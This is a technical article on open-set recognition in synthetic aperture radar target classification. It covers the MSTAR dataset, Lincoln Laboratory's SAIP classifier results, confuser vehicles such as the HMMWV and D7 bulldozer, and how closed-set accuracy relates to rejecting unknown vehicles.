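# Open-set recognition and confuser vehicles in military target classification

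## Known targets, confusers and the option to reject

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to find objects in sensor data and assign them to target types, such as a particular model of tank. The sensor may be a video or infrared camera, a laser or a radar. Much of the research on ground vehicles uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud and forms an image by combining the echoes that a moving radar collects along its path. Every ATR system is trained to name a finite list of types, but the area it observes also contains many other objects, including trucks, farm machinery, military vehicles not on the list, and dummies that imitate real targets. Open-set recognition is the task of naming the objects on the list and rejecting everything else as unknown.

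Most public experiments on this task use MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of radar images of military vehicles that a US research programme of the same name collected in the 1990s. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes the images as 128 pixels square, with a resolution of one foot (0.3 m) and views from all around each vehicle.

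### From a scene to a name

A radar scene can cover many square kilometres, nearly all of them empty of vehicles. Comparing every patch of ground with every known vehicle would waste most of the computation, so the classic design first discards background that is easy to rule out. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes such a design from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, consisting of a prescreener, a discriminator and a classifier.

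Take a tank parked in a field. The prescreener works on a coarse version of the image, with a resolution of 1 m, and looks for cells that outshine their surroundings. For each cell it takes the amplitude X of the radar return, and estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the local background from a ring of 80 cells around it. A gap between the cell and the ring keeps the tank's own bright pixels out of the background estimate. The cell counts as a detection if

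(X − μ) / σ > K,

where K is a constant that the designers choose. One tank usually sets off several cells, so the prescreener groups neighbouring detections and cuts out a square of the full-resolution image around each group. The usual name for such a cut-out is a chip.

The discriminator rejects trees, bushes and other natural clutter without identifying any object. It slides and rotates a vehicle-sized rectangle over the chip until the rectangle holds as much energy as possible, which gives the object's position and heading. It then measures how strongly the brightness varies inside the rectangle, how the brightest points are arranged in space, and what share of the total power comes from the brightest 5% of points. This last feature helps because a tank returns much of its power from a few very bright points, while the power from a bush is more spread out. The discriminator combines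 the three features into one distance and discards the chip if that distance is too large, but most buildings and bridges pass this test.

The classifier compares each remaining chip with stored reference images of three vehicles: a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer. If no reference correlates with the chip at 0.7 or better, the classifier labels the chip "clutter". Otherwise it names the vehicle that matches best. The correlation is a rejection score, a number used to decide whether to accept an object as a target, and 0.7 is the threshold.

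Four years later the same laboratory published a successor, built for SAIP, a project that pointed human image analysts to likely targets. In *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997) kept the three stages and ran them on data from the MSTAR programme. The gains at each stage look similar.

| Output of | 1993: false alarms per km² | 1993: camouflaged targets kept | 1997: false alarms per km² | 1997: targets kept |
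|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreener | 30 | 82% | 30 | 95% |
| Discriminator | 3 | 75% | about 1 | 90% |
| Classifier | 0.3 | 70% | about 0.1 | 80% |

The 1993 system also kept all its uncamouflaged targets at every stage, but this has no value as a test result because the designers had set the thresholds on those same images so that no targets would be lost. The figures in the bottom row are also based on very few objects. A density of 0.3 over the 5 km² of clutter in the 1993 test is one or two false alarms, and the 1997 figure comes from three.

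### Why one vehicle has many radar images

Turning a truck by a few degrees barely changes how it looks in a photograph, but can change its radar image much more. Most of the energy that returns from a vehicle comes from a handful of places, such as flat plates and inside corners, which reflect strongly towards the radar only when they face it. In the SAIP images of a cargo truck, for instance, the brightest spot is the corner where two walls of the truck bed meet its floor. When the truck is turned round, that spot disappears and another part of the vehicle appears bright.

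Small changes in viewing angle can also alter the echo. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe the standard model, which treats the echo as a sum of waves from separate reflectors, each dependent on radar frequency and viewing angle. These waves can reinforce or cancel one another. The SAIP data come from a radar at 9.6 GHz, a wavelength of about 3 cm. At that wavelength, a turn of roughly 2° is enough to take two reflectors 20 cm apart across the line of sight from reinforcement to cancellation. The radar's height above the horizon matters for similar reasons, and it also changes the shape of the shadow behind the vehicle.

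A classifier therefore has to store or learn many images of each vehicle. The SAIP classifier held 72 templates for each of ten vehicles, one for every 5° of heading. This allowed it to recognize them from any side, but a vehicle outside the ten could be mistaken for one of them if it closely matched any of the 720 templates.

### The forced choice

Without a minimum score, a classifier of this kind cannot reject an object as "none of these". As Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) explain in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, a closed-set classifier always returns the most likely of its known classes, so it mislabels any object from another class.

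Neural networks hide the problem behind numbers that look like probabilities. Suppose a network knows three classes, and for a chip of a real tank it produces these raw scores: tank 12, personnel carrier 6, howitzer 5. The usual last step, softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the outputs add up to 1:

p(tank) = e¹² / (e¹² + e⁶ + e⁵) ≈ 0.997.

Now suppose that a chip of a delivery van produces 2, −4 and −5. Every score is ten lower, which might suggest that something is wrong, but tank still scores highest, so the answer is still "tank". The softmax output is also still 0.997, because the common factor e⁻¹⁰ cancels. Softmax compares the known classes only with one another, so a high output means "much more like a tank than like a howitzer", which can be true of a van.

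These scores are invented, and a real network need not score a van this way, but the failure is common enough in practice. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, name overconfidence on unseen targets as one of the main drawbacks of deep networks in SAR work. In an experiment on bird photographs, reported in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), a classifier that used its top softmax output as the rejection score accepted 16.3% of unknown birds as known species. Among unknown birds with a confidence of at least 0.9, it accepted 44.2%. The second rate is higher partly because the threshold is applied to confidence itself. But together the two rates imply that about 37% of all the unknown birds reached a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a tester who read "0.9" as "almost certainly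 a known species" would have been badly misled. Radar data would be needed to tell how far this result applies to radar chips.

A reject option is any rule that lets the system decline to name an object. The 0.7 correlation rule in the 1993 system was one. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) states that existing ATR algorithms assume the same classes in training and testing. The 1993 system shows that this is too sweeping as history, though it is a fairer description of the benchmark papers. A reject option also depends on the quality of its score. A plain cut-off on class probability can still leave an unlimited region of possible images under a known name, a problem the literature calls open space risk.

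### What counts as unknown

A *known class* is a target type that the classifier's builders trained it to name; Flynn and colleagues call it a mission target. A *confuser* is a non-target object, usually a vehicle, that could be mistaken for a target. The most important fact about a confuser in a test is whether the builders had access to it.

An *in-library confuser* is a type whose images were used to build the classifier. In their experiment, Flynn and colleagues trained on ten mission targets and three in-library confusers, and gave the confusers a single label meaning "not a target". An *out-of-library confuser* is a type that the builders did not use at all, and only these confusers simulate an encounter with a new type. The distinction depends on the classifier, so the same cargo truck can be in-library for one system and out-of-library for another. If a developer uses the truck's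 images, even just to choose a threshold, it is no longer out-of-library for that system.

*Clutter* is background that resembles a target. It can be natural, such as trees and rocks, or man-made, such as buildings, fences and bridges. A *decoy* is an object built to imitate a target. A separate term is useful because a decoy's maker is trying to deceive the classifier, whereas a truck resembles a tank by accident.

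A new version of a known vehicle is still a known target, so rejecting it is an error. In the SAIP test, the classifier had templates from one T72 tank and was tested on a second T72 that carried fuel drums on its rear. At the finest conventional resolution, it wrongly rejected 39 of the 255 images of the second tank.

### Unknown, unusual and ambiguous

*Known Meets Unknown* (2025) gives the usual formal statement of open-set recognition. Training images carry labels from 1 to K. Test images may also belong to an extra class, K + 1, which stands for everything else. The system must classify known objects correctly and reject unknown ones by labelling them K + 1. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) also stresses the need for both correct classification and rejection.

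Unlike open-set recognition, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that are unlike the training data, whether or not the system also gives a class label. The two tasks often agree, but not always. A known tank seen from a much steeper angle than in any training image is out of distribution, but an open-set recognizer should still name it. An unlisted vehicle may also produce a chip that closely resembles the training images of a listed one. An OOD detector would not flag that chip, although an open-set recognizer should reject it. The discriminator stage at Lincoln Laboratory is an early relative of OOD detectors. In *Discriminating Targets from Clutter*, Kreithen, Halversen and Owirka describe it as a one-class rule that measures how target-like an object is without identifying its type.

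A system may also refuse to classify an object because two known classes fit it about equally well. Suppose the three raw scores for a chip are tank 5.0, personnel carrier 4.9 and howitzer −3. Softmax splits almost evenly between the first two classes, and a cautious system might decline to choose. Mahdavi and Carvalho trace this kind of reject option to Chow, who derived the best thresholds for it on the assumption that the probabilities of all the classes are known in advance. It protects against mixing up two known classes but does little about unknown objects, which need not fall near the border between known classes. With some classifiers, confidence grows with distance from the border, so objects less like the known classes can be mislabelled with more confidence. The two kinds of refusal also call for different actions from the user, because "a target, type uncertain" may deserve a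 closer look at once, while "not on the list" may not. If the system prints "unknown" for both, the user can't tell which one applies.

### Counting the errors

A system that accepts or rejects each object and names those it accepts has four outcomes to count besides the correct rejection of a non-target. The table gives counts of each for the SAIP classifier at 0.3 m resolution with conventional image processing, summed over the rows of the table in Novak and colleagues. The known targets are six vehicles of three types in the classifier's library, but none of the six was used to make the templates. The non-targets are two confusers outside the library, a light utility vehicle (the HMMWV) and a cargo truck (the M35).

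| Object in the chip | Decision | Outcome | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class | Accepted, right name | Correct naming | 1,468 |
| Known class | Accepted, wrong name | Misnaming | 4 |
| Known class | Rejected | False rejection | 55 |
| Non-target | Accepted under any name | False alarm | 61 |
| Non-target | Rejected | Correct rejection | 438 |

*Pd*, the probability of detection, is the fraction of targets that the system accepts, which is (1,468 + 4) / 1,527, or 96.4%. Pd includes targets that the system accepts but misnames, so it does not measure naming accuracy. The false-rejection rate is the remaining 3.6%. *Pfa*, the probability of false alarm, is the fraction of non-targets that the system accepts, which is 61 / 499, or 12.2%.

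The 12.2% Pfa averages very different results for two vehicles. The classifier accepted 57 of 244 HMMWV images (23%), most often as an M113 personnel carrier, but only 4 of 255 images of the M35 truck (under 2%). Testing on the M35 alone would have made the classifier look much better, because Pfa depends on the choice of non-targets as well as on the classifier.

*False-alarm density* is the number of false alarms per square kilometre searched. It depends on the classifier and on how many target-like objects stand on each square kilometre, so it carries over to new terrain only if the terrain is similar. It depends just as much on which kinds of object are counted. The density of 0.1 per km² for the full SAIP chain comes from clutter imagery alone. In a separate trial, the same final-stage classifier accepted 110 of 194 HMMWV images, so the density would have been much higher if a column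 of HMMWVs had been driving through the scene.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold. A stricter threshold lowers both Pd and Pfa. A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* shows this trade-off by plotting Pd against Pfa for every possible threshold. The Lincoln Laboratory papers put false-alarm density on the horizontal axis instead, so their curves are not directly comparable with ordinary ROC curves.

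*AUROC* is the area under the curve of Pd against Pfa. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores as more target-like than a randomly chosen non-target. If three targets score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two non-targets score 0.6 and 0.2, the target scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require a threshold, but a fielded system does.

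Flynn and colleagues treat the *confuser* as the class to detect, so their error rates are easy to misread. Their true-positive rate is the fraction of confusers that the system flags, which is 1 − Pfa, and their false-positive rate is the fraction of mission targets that it wrongly flags, which is 1 − Pd. A "5% false-positive rate" in their usage therefore means that the system rejects one real target in twenty, and it does not measure how many confusers the system accepts. AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

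## What closed-set accuracy shows about unknown vehicles

The standard MSTAR test contains no unknown vehicles. The same types appear in training and testing, which Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf criticize as unrealistic. The test therefore measures closed-set accuracy, the share of chips classified correctly when every chip shows a known class. On MSTAR this share is close to 100%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*, report up to 99% for common networks and had to shrink the training set before differences between designs became visible.

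A closed-set score of 99% can't establish that a classifier has learned what each vehicle looks like and so will reject one that looks different, though this may be true of a particular classifier.

### Same accuracy, different decisions

Let the test set be N chips x₁ to x_N, all of known classes, with true names y₁ to y_N, and let f(x) be the name that the classifier gives to chip x. Then

closed-set accuracy = (number of chips with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N.

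Closed-set accuracy doesn't count chips of unknown vehicles. Two classifiers with a reject option could correctly identify the same 990 of 1,000 known-class chips and reject none of the 1,000. If both were then given 200 chips of delivery vans, the first might reject all 200 and the second might accept all 200 as tanks. Both would still have 99% accuracy, but Pfa would be 0% for the first and 100% for the second.

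High closed-set accuracy implies good rejection of unknown vehicles only if the features that separate the known types also give other objects low scores. This is an empirical assumption, and it can easily fail. If three known vehicles differ clearly in length, a classifier that measures only length can identify all three perfectly, but it will also accept a van that is the same length as one of them. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf report that the backgrounds of MSTAR images are so strongly correlated that recognition rates can stay high even when the target is absent from the scene. Accuracy that comes from the background shows little about how the classifier handles vehicles, known or unknown.

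### The SAIP experiment

The 1997 Lincoln Laboratory experiment is useful here because Novak and colleagues ran one type of classifier on images of different quality and published every decision. The classifier's library held ten vehicles: the BMP2, BTR60, BTR70, M2 and M113 (all armoured troop carriers or infantry fighting vehicles), the M1 and T72 tanks, the M109 and M110 self-propelled guns, and the M548 cargo carrier. The known targets in the test were two further examples each of the BMP2, M2 and T72, and the confusers were the HMMWV and the M35 truck.

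The classifier measured the mean squared difference between a chip and each template, and labeled the chip "unknown" if no template matched well enough. Novak and colleagues built one version each for 0.3 m, 0.5 m and 1.0 m resolution, and two more for images sharpened from 0.3 m to about 0.15 m and from 1.0 m to about 0.5 m. The counts below are theirs, summed over the six known vehicles, and the percentages are calculated from them.

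| Resolution | Known targets named correctly | Known targets rejected | HMMWV rejected | M35 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m (sharpened) | 1,483 of 1,526 (97.2%) | 37 (2.4%) | 223 of 244 (91.4%) | 248 of 255 (97.3%) |
| 0.3 m | 1,468 of 1,527 (96.1%) | 55 (3.6%) | 187 of 244 (76.6%) | 251 of 255 (98.4%) |
| 0.5 m | 1,402 of 1,528 (91.8%) | 50 (3.3%) | 61 of 244 (25.0%) | 242 of 255 (94.9%) |
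| 0.5 m (sharpened) | 1,166 of 1,528 (76.3%) | 105 (6.9%) | 93 of 244 (38.1%) | 230 of 255 (90.2%) |
| 1.0 m | 724 of 1,528 (47.4%) | 84 (5.5%) | 22 of 244 (9.0%) | 175 of 255 (68.6%) |

The accuracy column is slightly stricter than ordinary closed-set accuracy, because a known target that the classifier rejects counts as an error.

In the second and third rows, going from 0.3 m to 0.5 m lowers accuracy on known targets by about four points. Rejection of the M35 falls by about the same amount, but rejection of the HMMWV falls from 77% to 25%. A looser threshold is unlikely to explain this, since the two versions rejected almost the same share of real targets (3.6% and 3.3%). Judged by accuracy alone, the classifier would seem only slightly worse, even though its false-alarm rate on HMMWVs rose from 23% to 75%.

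The labels that the classifier gave the HMMWV images explain why the results on known targets gave so little warning. At 0.3 m it accepted 57 of the images and labeled 37 of them M113. At 0.5 m it accepted 183, labeling 115 as M113, 29 as BMP2, 14 as M2 and 25 as six other types. The M113 templates had become far too easy to match, at least for a small boxy vehicle. Yet the classifier mistook only 2 of the 1,528 known-target images at that resolution for an M113. The test included no actual M113, and seven of the ten types in the library had no independent test vehicle. The false matches occurred in a part of the image space that contained few known-target images.

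Novak and colleagues summarize each version in a single "probability of correct classification", which counts a rejected confuser as a correct answer. It is 93.9% at 0.3 m, 84.1% at 0.5 m and 45.4% at 1.0 m, and they conclude that reliable performance on this target set needs a resolution of 0.5 m or better. That seems fair for naming BMP2s and T72s, but it is poor advice where HMMWVs are common, because at 0.5 m the classifier accepted three out of four HMMWV images as enemy armour, friendly armour or another target. The 84.1% combines 91.8% on known targets with 60.7% on confusers, and the confuser figure combines 25% on HMMWVs with 95% on the other confusers.

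A classifier that is less accurate on known targets can be better at rejecting unknown vehicles. The sharpened 0.5 m version identified only 76.3% of known targets correctly, far fewer than the conventional 0.5 m version, but it rejected more HMMWVs (93 against 61) and more confusers overall (323 of 499 against 303). It did slightly worse on the M35. Some of its overall advantage may come from being stricter in general, since it also rejected twice as many real targets.

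These results come from one HMMWV and one M35, each imaged by radar from many angles, and from template matching rather than a neural network, so they can't give a typical false-alarm rate for modern classifiers. They do show that a classifier that is accurate on known vehicles can still be very bad at rejecting an ordinary military vehicle it doesn't know.

### Sandia's bulldozer

In a simple, more recent experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, Bray and Erteza (2021, *Next-Gen SAR ATR*) trained a neural network to separate vehicles from natural clutter. They trained it on nine MSTAR vehicle types plus clutter, with only two possible outputs, "target" and "clutter". They used the D7 bulldozer, which other MSTAR studies often include as a known type, only for testing.

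The network labelled 2,912 of 2,929 chips of the nine trained types as targets, and 20,320 of 20,325 clutter chips as clutter. It labelled all 274 D7 chips as targets.

Bray and Erteza were working on a filter that removes clutter at the detection stage, so that image analysts and later software have less to examine. Such a filter should let every vehicle through, whether or not it is on any list. The network was trained without bulldozers but still classified all of them as vehicles, which is a success for this purpose.

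For a classifier whose targets are the nine trained types, the same 274 decisions are all false alarms, and Pfa on the D7 is 100%. A better result was unlikely because the network could reject the D7 only by calling it natural clutter, and a bulldozer presumably looks more like a tank than like a tree. In a complete system, the stage that names vehicles would still have to reject the D7. Neither SAIP's low false-alarm density on clutter nor the Sandia network's near-perfect clutter score is evidence of performance on other vehicles.

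The slide's summary figures are implicitly based on the first view. Its 99.47% accuracy on targets is correct only if the 274 D7 chips count as correct, which makes 3,186 of 3,203. The nine trained types alone give 2,912 of 2,929, or 99.42%. The slide's overall accuracy of 99.91% also counts the D7 chips as correct. Counting them all as errors lowers it only to 98.74%, because the bulldozer makes up just 1.2% of the test chips.

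### The evidence that better classifiers reject better

A high closed-set score may still be decent evidence that a classifier will reject unknown vehicles, if accuracy and rejection usually improve together. Two classifiers could have the same accuracy and differ on every unknown, but perhaps real classifiers rarely do.

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) make the best-known case that networks with higher closed-set accuracy also tend to be better at detecting unknowns. They trained networks on some classes of standard image collections (handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs), held back the other classes as unknowns, and compared closed-set accuracy with AUROC. Across three training methods and several collections, the correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. They repeated the comparison with many network designs on ImageNet,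 a large collection of photographs, using 1,000 known categories and two sets of 1,000 unknown ones. The correlation was 0.88 for unknowns close in meaning to the known categories and 0.63 for distant ones. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both.

They also tested whether improving the closed-set classifier would make it better at detecting unknowns. They trained the network for longer, on more varied versions of the images, and with other standard improvements, and used the top softmax output as the rejection score. On one benchmark with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, this raised AUROC from a previously published 0.577 to 0.827, without any component designed specifically for unknowns.

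Their explanation is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the chips to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, it is right about 80% of the time. In theory, common training methods produce calibrated classifiers given unlimited data, so a network with fewer test errors should also be better calibrated. It should then be unsure when it is likely to be wrong, and would be expected to be unsure about unknowns too. This last step is weak because calibration is defined over chips of known classes, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on tanks and personnel carriers while giving every van a confidence of 0.99.

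Part of the link also comes from the way AUROC is calculated. In the random pairs that AUROC compares, the known-class image is one that the classifier names correctly with probability *a*, the closed-set accuracy. AUROC therefore splits into two parts, as *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) sets out:

AUROC = *a* × AUROC(correctly named vs unknown) + (1 − *a*) × AUROC(misnamed vs unknown).

Softmax confidence usually separates correctly classified known images from unknown ones much better than it separates misclassified known images from unknown ones, because misclassified images tend to get low confidence too. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.907 and 0.677 for the two cases. If those values stay fixed, raising closed-set accuracy from 76% to 90% raises the overall AUROC from 0.85 to 0.88. This can happen without any change in the unknown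 images' scores, in which case the classifier would accept just as many of them at the same threshold.

### Later tests of the link

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, ranked 525 ready-made ImageNet classifiers by accuracy and by detection AUROC. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.65, which made accuracy the best single predictor of AUROC in the study. But among the most accurate fifth of the models, the correlation dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43.

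*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) reports a smaller comparison with the opposite result. The same kind of network, trained with the same method under two sets of training options, reached accuracies of 92.99% and 91.02%, and the more accurate version was worse at detecting images from other collections. This is weaker evidence against Vaze and colleagues than it might seem, because it covers only one pair of settings and many of the outside images differ from the training images in much more than their class.

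Krumpl and colleagues ran the most careful test. They fixed the network design (ResNet-50) and the training images (ImageNet), and varied only the training method. They tested the resulting 56 models with 21 rejection methods on eight sets of unknown images. Among models up to the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50, about 76%, AUROC rose with accuracy (Spearman correlation 0.38). Above that point, it fell slightly (−0.08). Across all the models, the correlation was 0.04, close to zero.

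The decline was steep for some rejection methods and absent for others. Krumpl and colleagues attribute it to strong regularization, meaning training techniques such as blending two images into one. These techniques help the network identify known classes but narrow the range of its output scores, so the scores for known and unknown images overlap more. In their analysis, the pairing of model and rejection method accounted for 21% of the variance in AUROC, much more than either did alone.

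These results conflict less than they first appear to. Vaze and colleagues got their largest improvement by starting from a poorly trained network, and their near-perfect correlation within the ResNet family comes from networks of different sizes. Krumpl and colleagues also found that improving weak models helped, but that raising the accuracy of a fixed-size network further did not. Together, the results suggest that a bad classifier is usually bad at rejection too, but that among good classifiers accuracy is a much weaker guide to rejection. Krumpl and colleagues worked mainly with one network design, so the exact accuracy at which the benefit stops probably doesn't carry over to others.

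The link between closed-set accuracy and open-set performance is weakest among highly accurate classifiers, such as those with 99% accuracy on MSTAR. Xiao and colleagues report a positive link on MSTAR, but their evidence is weak because they compare their own method with only three others and measure open-set performance with scores that mix known and unknown vehicles. In their main test, seven types were known and three (the BMP2, BTR70 and T72) were unknown, and accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%. Of the 2,425 test chips they list, 1,838 show known types, so a classifier that named all of those correctly and rejected nothing would get 76% of all the chips right. A score that depends so heavily on naming known vehicles is bound to rise somewhat with closed-set accuracy, even if the classifier gets no better at rejecting unknown ones.

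### From many models to one false-alarm rate

Even if closed-set accuracy were strongly linked to rejection of unknown vehicles in radar too, a tester could not infer the false-alarm rate for a particular vehicle from accuracy alone. The SAIP table illustrates this, though it has only five rows and image quality drives all the results. Spearman's correlation between accuracy and rejection is 0.9 for both the HMMWV and the M35, which makes accuracy an excellent predictor by the standard of the ImageNet studies. Yet the classifier with 91.8% accuracy accepted 75% of HMMWV images and 5% of M35 images, so its false-alarm rates for the two vehicles differed by a factor of about fifteen.

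The correlation between closed-set accuracy and false-alarm rate doesn't show how high the false-alarm rates are. If three classifiers with accuracies of 90%, 94% and 98% have false-alarm rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, the correlation is −1. It is also −1 if their false-alarm rates are 6%, 5% and 4%. A tester who knows only the accuracies and the correlation can tell that the third classifier has the lowest false-alarm rate, but not whether that rate is acceptable. Predicting the actual rate requires fitting a line to false-alarm rates measured on similar vehicles, with similar classifiers and a comparable threshold, and those measurements already involve testing with unknown vehicles.

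Individual models scatter around a line fitted to predict AUROC from closed-set accuracy. For a correlation of *r*, the line's typical error is √(1 − *r*²) times the original spread between models. That is 31% of the spread at a correlation of 0.95, but 78% at 0.63, the value Vaze and colleagues found for their distant unknowns on ImageNet. AUROC is also an average over all thresholds and, in this case, over 1,000 unknown categories, whereas a user has one threshold and may be concerned about one type of truck.

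How closely unknown objects resemble the known classes matters a great deal. Vaze and colleagues tested one classifier of bird species on two groups of unknown birds. Its closed-set accuracy was 86.2%, but its AUROC was 0.88 on the group less like the known species and 0.79 on the more similar group. Galil and colleagues found that most unknown categories were among the hardest for at least one model and among the easiest for another, so a good average gives little assurance about a particular object. Some unknown objects fool almost every model. The viceroy butterfly closely resembles the monarch, which is one of ImageNet's known categories, and all 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs, even though their accuracy varied widely.

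Closed-set accuracy is still useful when a tester must choose between candidates and has no confuser images yet. A classifier that is bad at telling known types apart is unlikely to be good at rejecting unknown ones, and the 1.0 m version of the SAIP classifier was bad at both. But a difference between 98% and 99% is almost no reason to prefer one candidate over another. Krumpl and colleagues advise users of heavily tuned networks to choose rejection methods based on distances or feature statistics, whose results varied less with training, or to run an evaluation tailored to their own model.

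## Choosing confuser vehicles from the MSTAR data

Most researchers get their out-of-library vehicles by leaving some of the MSTAR vehicle types out of training. The results depend heavily on which types they leave out, and MSTAR offers fewer good choices than you might expect from its thousands of chips.

### What the public release contains

In 2003 the US Air Force released AdaptSAPS, a package of MSTAR data and software for testing ATR systems that keep learning while in use. In *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross count 17,096 chips of 23 objects: 22 vehicles of ten types and a calibration object called SLICY, made of simple geometric shapes. The table shows their counts summed by type. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar looks. Most researchers train on chips taken at 17° and test on those taken at 15°. The last column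 shows the split that Xiao and colleagues used.

| Type | Description | Objects | Chips at 15° | Chips at all angles | Role in AdaptSAPS | Role in the seven-type split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | self-propelled howitzer | 1 | 274 | 1,164 | target | known |
| BMP2 | infantry fighting vehicle | 3 | 587 | 1,285 | target | unknown |
| BRDM2 | scout car | 1 | 274 | 1,415 | target | known |
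| BTR60 | wheeled troop carrier | 1 | 195 | 451 | target | known |
| BTR70 | wheeled troop carrier | 1 | 196 | 429 | target | unknown |
| T62 | tank | 1 | 273 | 572 | target | known |
| T72 | tank | 11 | 2,771 | 6,694 | target | unknown |
| ZSU23/4 | anti-aircraft gun | 1 | 274 | 1,401 | target | known |
| D7 | bulldozer | 1 | 274 | 573 | confuser | known |
| ZIL131 | truck | 1 | 274 | 573 | confuser | known |
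| SLICY | calibration object | 1 | 274 | 2,539 | confuser | not used |

Only the T72 and BMP2 are represented by more than one vehicle, and T72s account for 39% of the chips. All 573 D7 chips show the same bulldozer, serial number 92v13015, and all 573 ZIL131 chips show the only truck in the data, serial number E12. A tester can use these chips to measure how rejection changes with heading, but not how it would change with a different blade or cargo bed.

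The choice is even narrower at steep depression angles. Of the three AdaptSAPS confusers, only SLICY can be used for a test at 30° or more. It has chips at nine angles from 15° to 45°, while the D7 and the ZIL131 have chips only at 15° and 17°. The 2S1, the BRDM2, the ZSU23/4 and one of the T72s also have chips at 30° and 45°.

MSTAR also includes 100 large scenes of background. Wise and colleagues ran a prescreener over them and obtained 1,160 target-like clutter chips, which they sorted into six categories:

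- isolated man-made objects, such as small buildings and vehicles (345)
- isolated natural objects, such as trees and rocks (310)
- edges and corners of man-made things, such as fences and roads (189)
- natural edges and corners, such as tree lines and streams (73)
- uniform man-made areas, such as large roofs and parking lots (122)
- uniform natural areas, such as grass and forest canopy (120)

The category counts add up to 1,159, one short of the stated total. The first category is the closest to a real confuser test, but it mixes vehicles with buildings under one label. A tester who wants a false-alarm rate for vehicles would have to separate the vehicles from the buildings in those 345 chips.

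Wise and colleagues also note that the data are "completely unsequestered", meaning that the Air Force held none of them back from developers. This matters little to researchers who train the classifier themselves and choose its training data. But people evaluating a finished product can't assume that a public MSTAR vehicle is out-of-library, so they need images that the developer has never had.

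### Target in one test, confuser in another

In AdaptSAPS, the system under test only has to decide whether a chip contains a target. The targets are always the same eight types of combat vehicle, and the non-targets are always the D7 bulldozer, the ZIL131, SLICY and clutter. Wise and colleagues call this "one particular definition" of a target and suggest that later versions might make it easier to change. The division is based on military interest, since nothing in a bulldozer's radar image makes it a confuser.

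Other work on the same images divides them differently. An example classifier from the software company MathWorks has eight classes, including the D7, the ZIL131 and even SLICY. Bray and Erteza used the D7 as a vehicle that their clutter filter should let through. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) treats all ten MSTAR vehicle types as classes, which leaves none to serve as an unknown, and uses a separate set of confuser images.

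In *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004) tested rejection on two "standard confusers" from earlier work and on two new ones. They also tested a classifier with eight target types and two confusers, and one with all ten types as targets. Because the totals match, the confusers in the eight-target test were probably ordinary MSTAR vehicles that became targets in the ten-target test. MSTAR has no agreed set of confusers, so papers that mention "standard confusers" should list their types and serial numbers.

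The seven-type split, which Xiao and colleagues took from an earlier paper, almost reverses the AdaptSAPS roles. The bulldozer and the truck are known types and all three unknowns are combat vehicles, so the test measures only whether a classifier rejects combat vehicles outside the known types. A false alarm in AdaptSAPS means that a bulldozer, a truck or a patch of clutter is classified as a combat vehicle, whereas in the seven-type split it can mean that a T72 is classified as a T62 or as a truck. These errors have very different consequences, and a single "unknown rejection" score does not distinguish them.

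The two designs also differ in how closely the unknowns resemble the known types. The seven-type split trains on the T72 and BTR70, and two of its three unknowns, the T62 and BTR60, are close relatives of these vehicles. The AdaptSAPS confusers have no close relatives among the AdaptSAPS targets. The seven-type split is therefore probably harder, at least for a classifier that relies on vehicle shape.

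The usual measure of how demanding an open-set test is does not capture this. Xiao and colleagues define openness as

openness = 1 − √(2K / (K + T)),

where K is the number of types in training and T the number in testing. With seven types in training and ten in testing, openness is 1 − √(14/17), or about 0.09. With three in training it would be 0.32. The formula uses only the number of types, so replacing the T72 with SLICY would leave openness unchanged, even though a calibration object should be much easier to tell from a T62 than another tank is.

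### Two collection sites

The MSTAR images come from two collections with the same radar. Collection 1 took place near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995, and Collection 2 at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. If the known vehicles in a test come from one site and the unknown vehicles from the other, a classifier might reject the unknowns because of the ground around them.

The seven-type split comes close to this arrangement. Folder names in the public release include the collection number, and the code repository *AConvNet pytorch* lists the 2S1, the BRDM2, the ZSU23/4 and the T72 with serial number A64 under Collection 2. Each has 298 or 299 chips at 17°. The T62, the D7 and the ZIL131 have 299 chips each at that angle, and seven more T72s have 296 to 299, so they very probably come from Eglin too. The BMP2s, the BTR70 and the remaining three T72s have only 228 to 233,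 which suggests they come from Huntsville. Xiao and colleagues used one of those three T72s, serial number 132.

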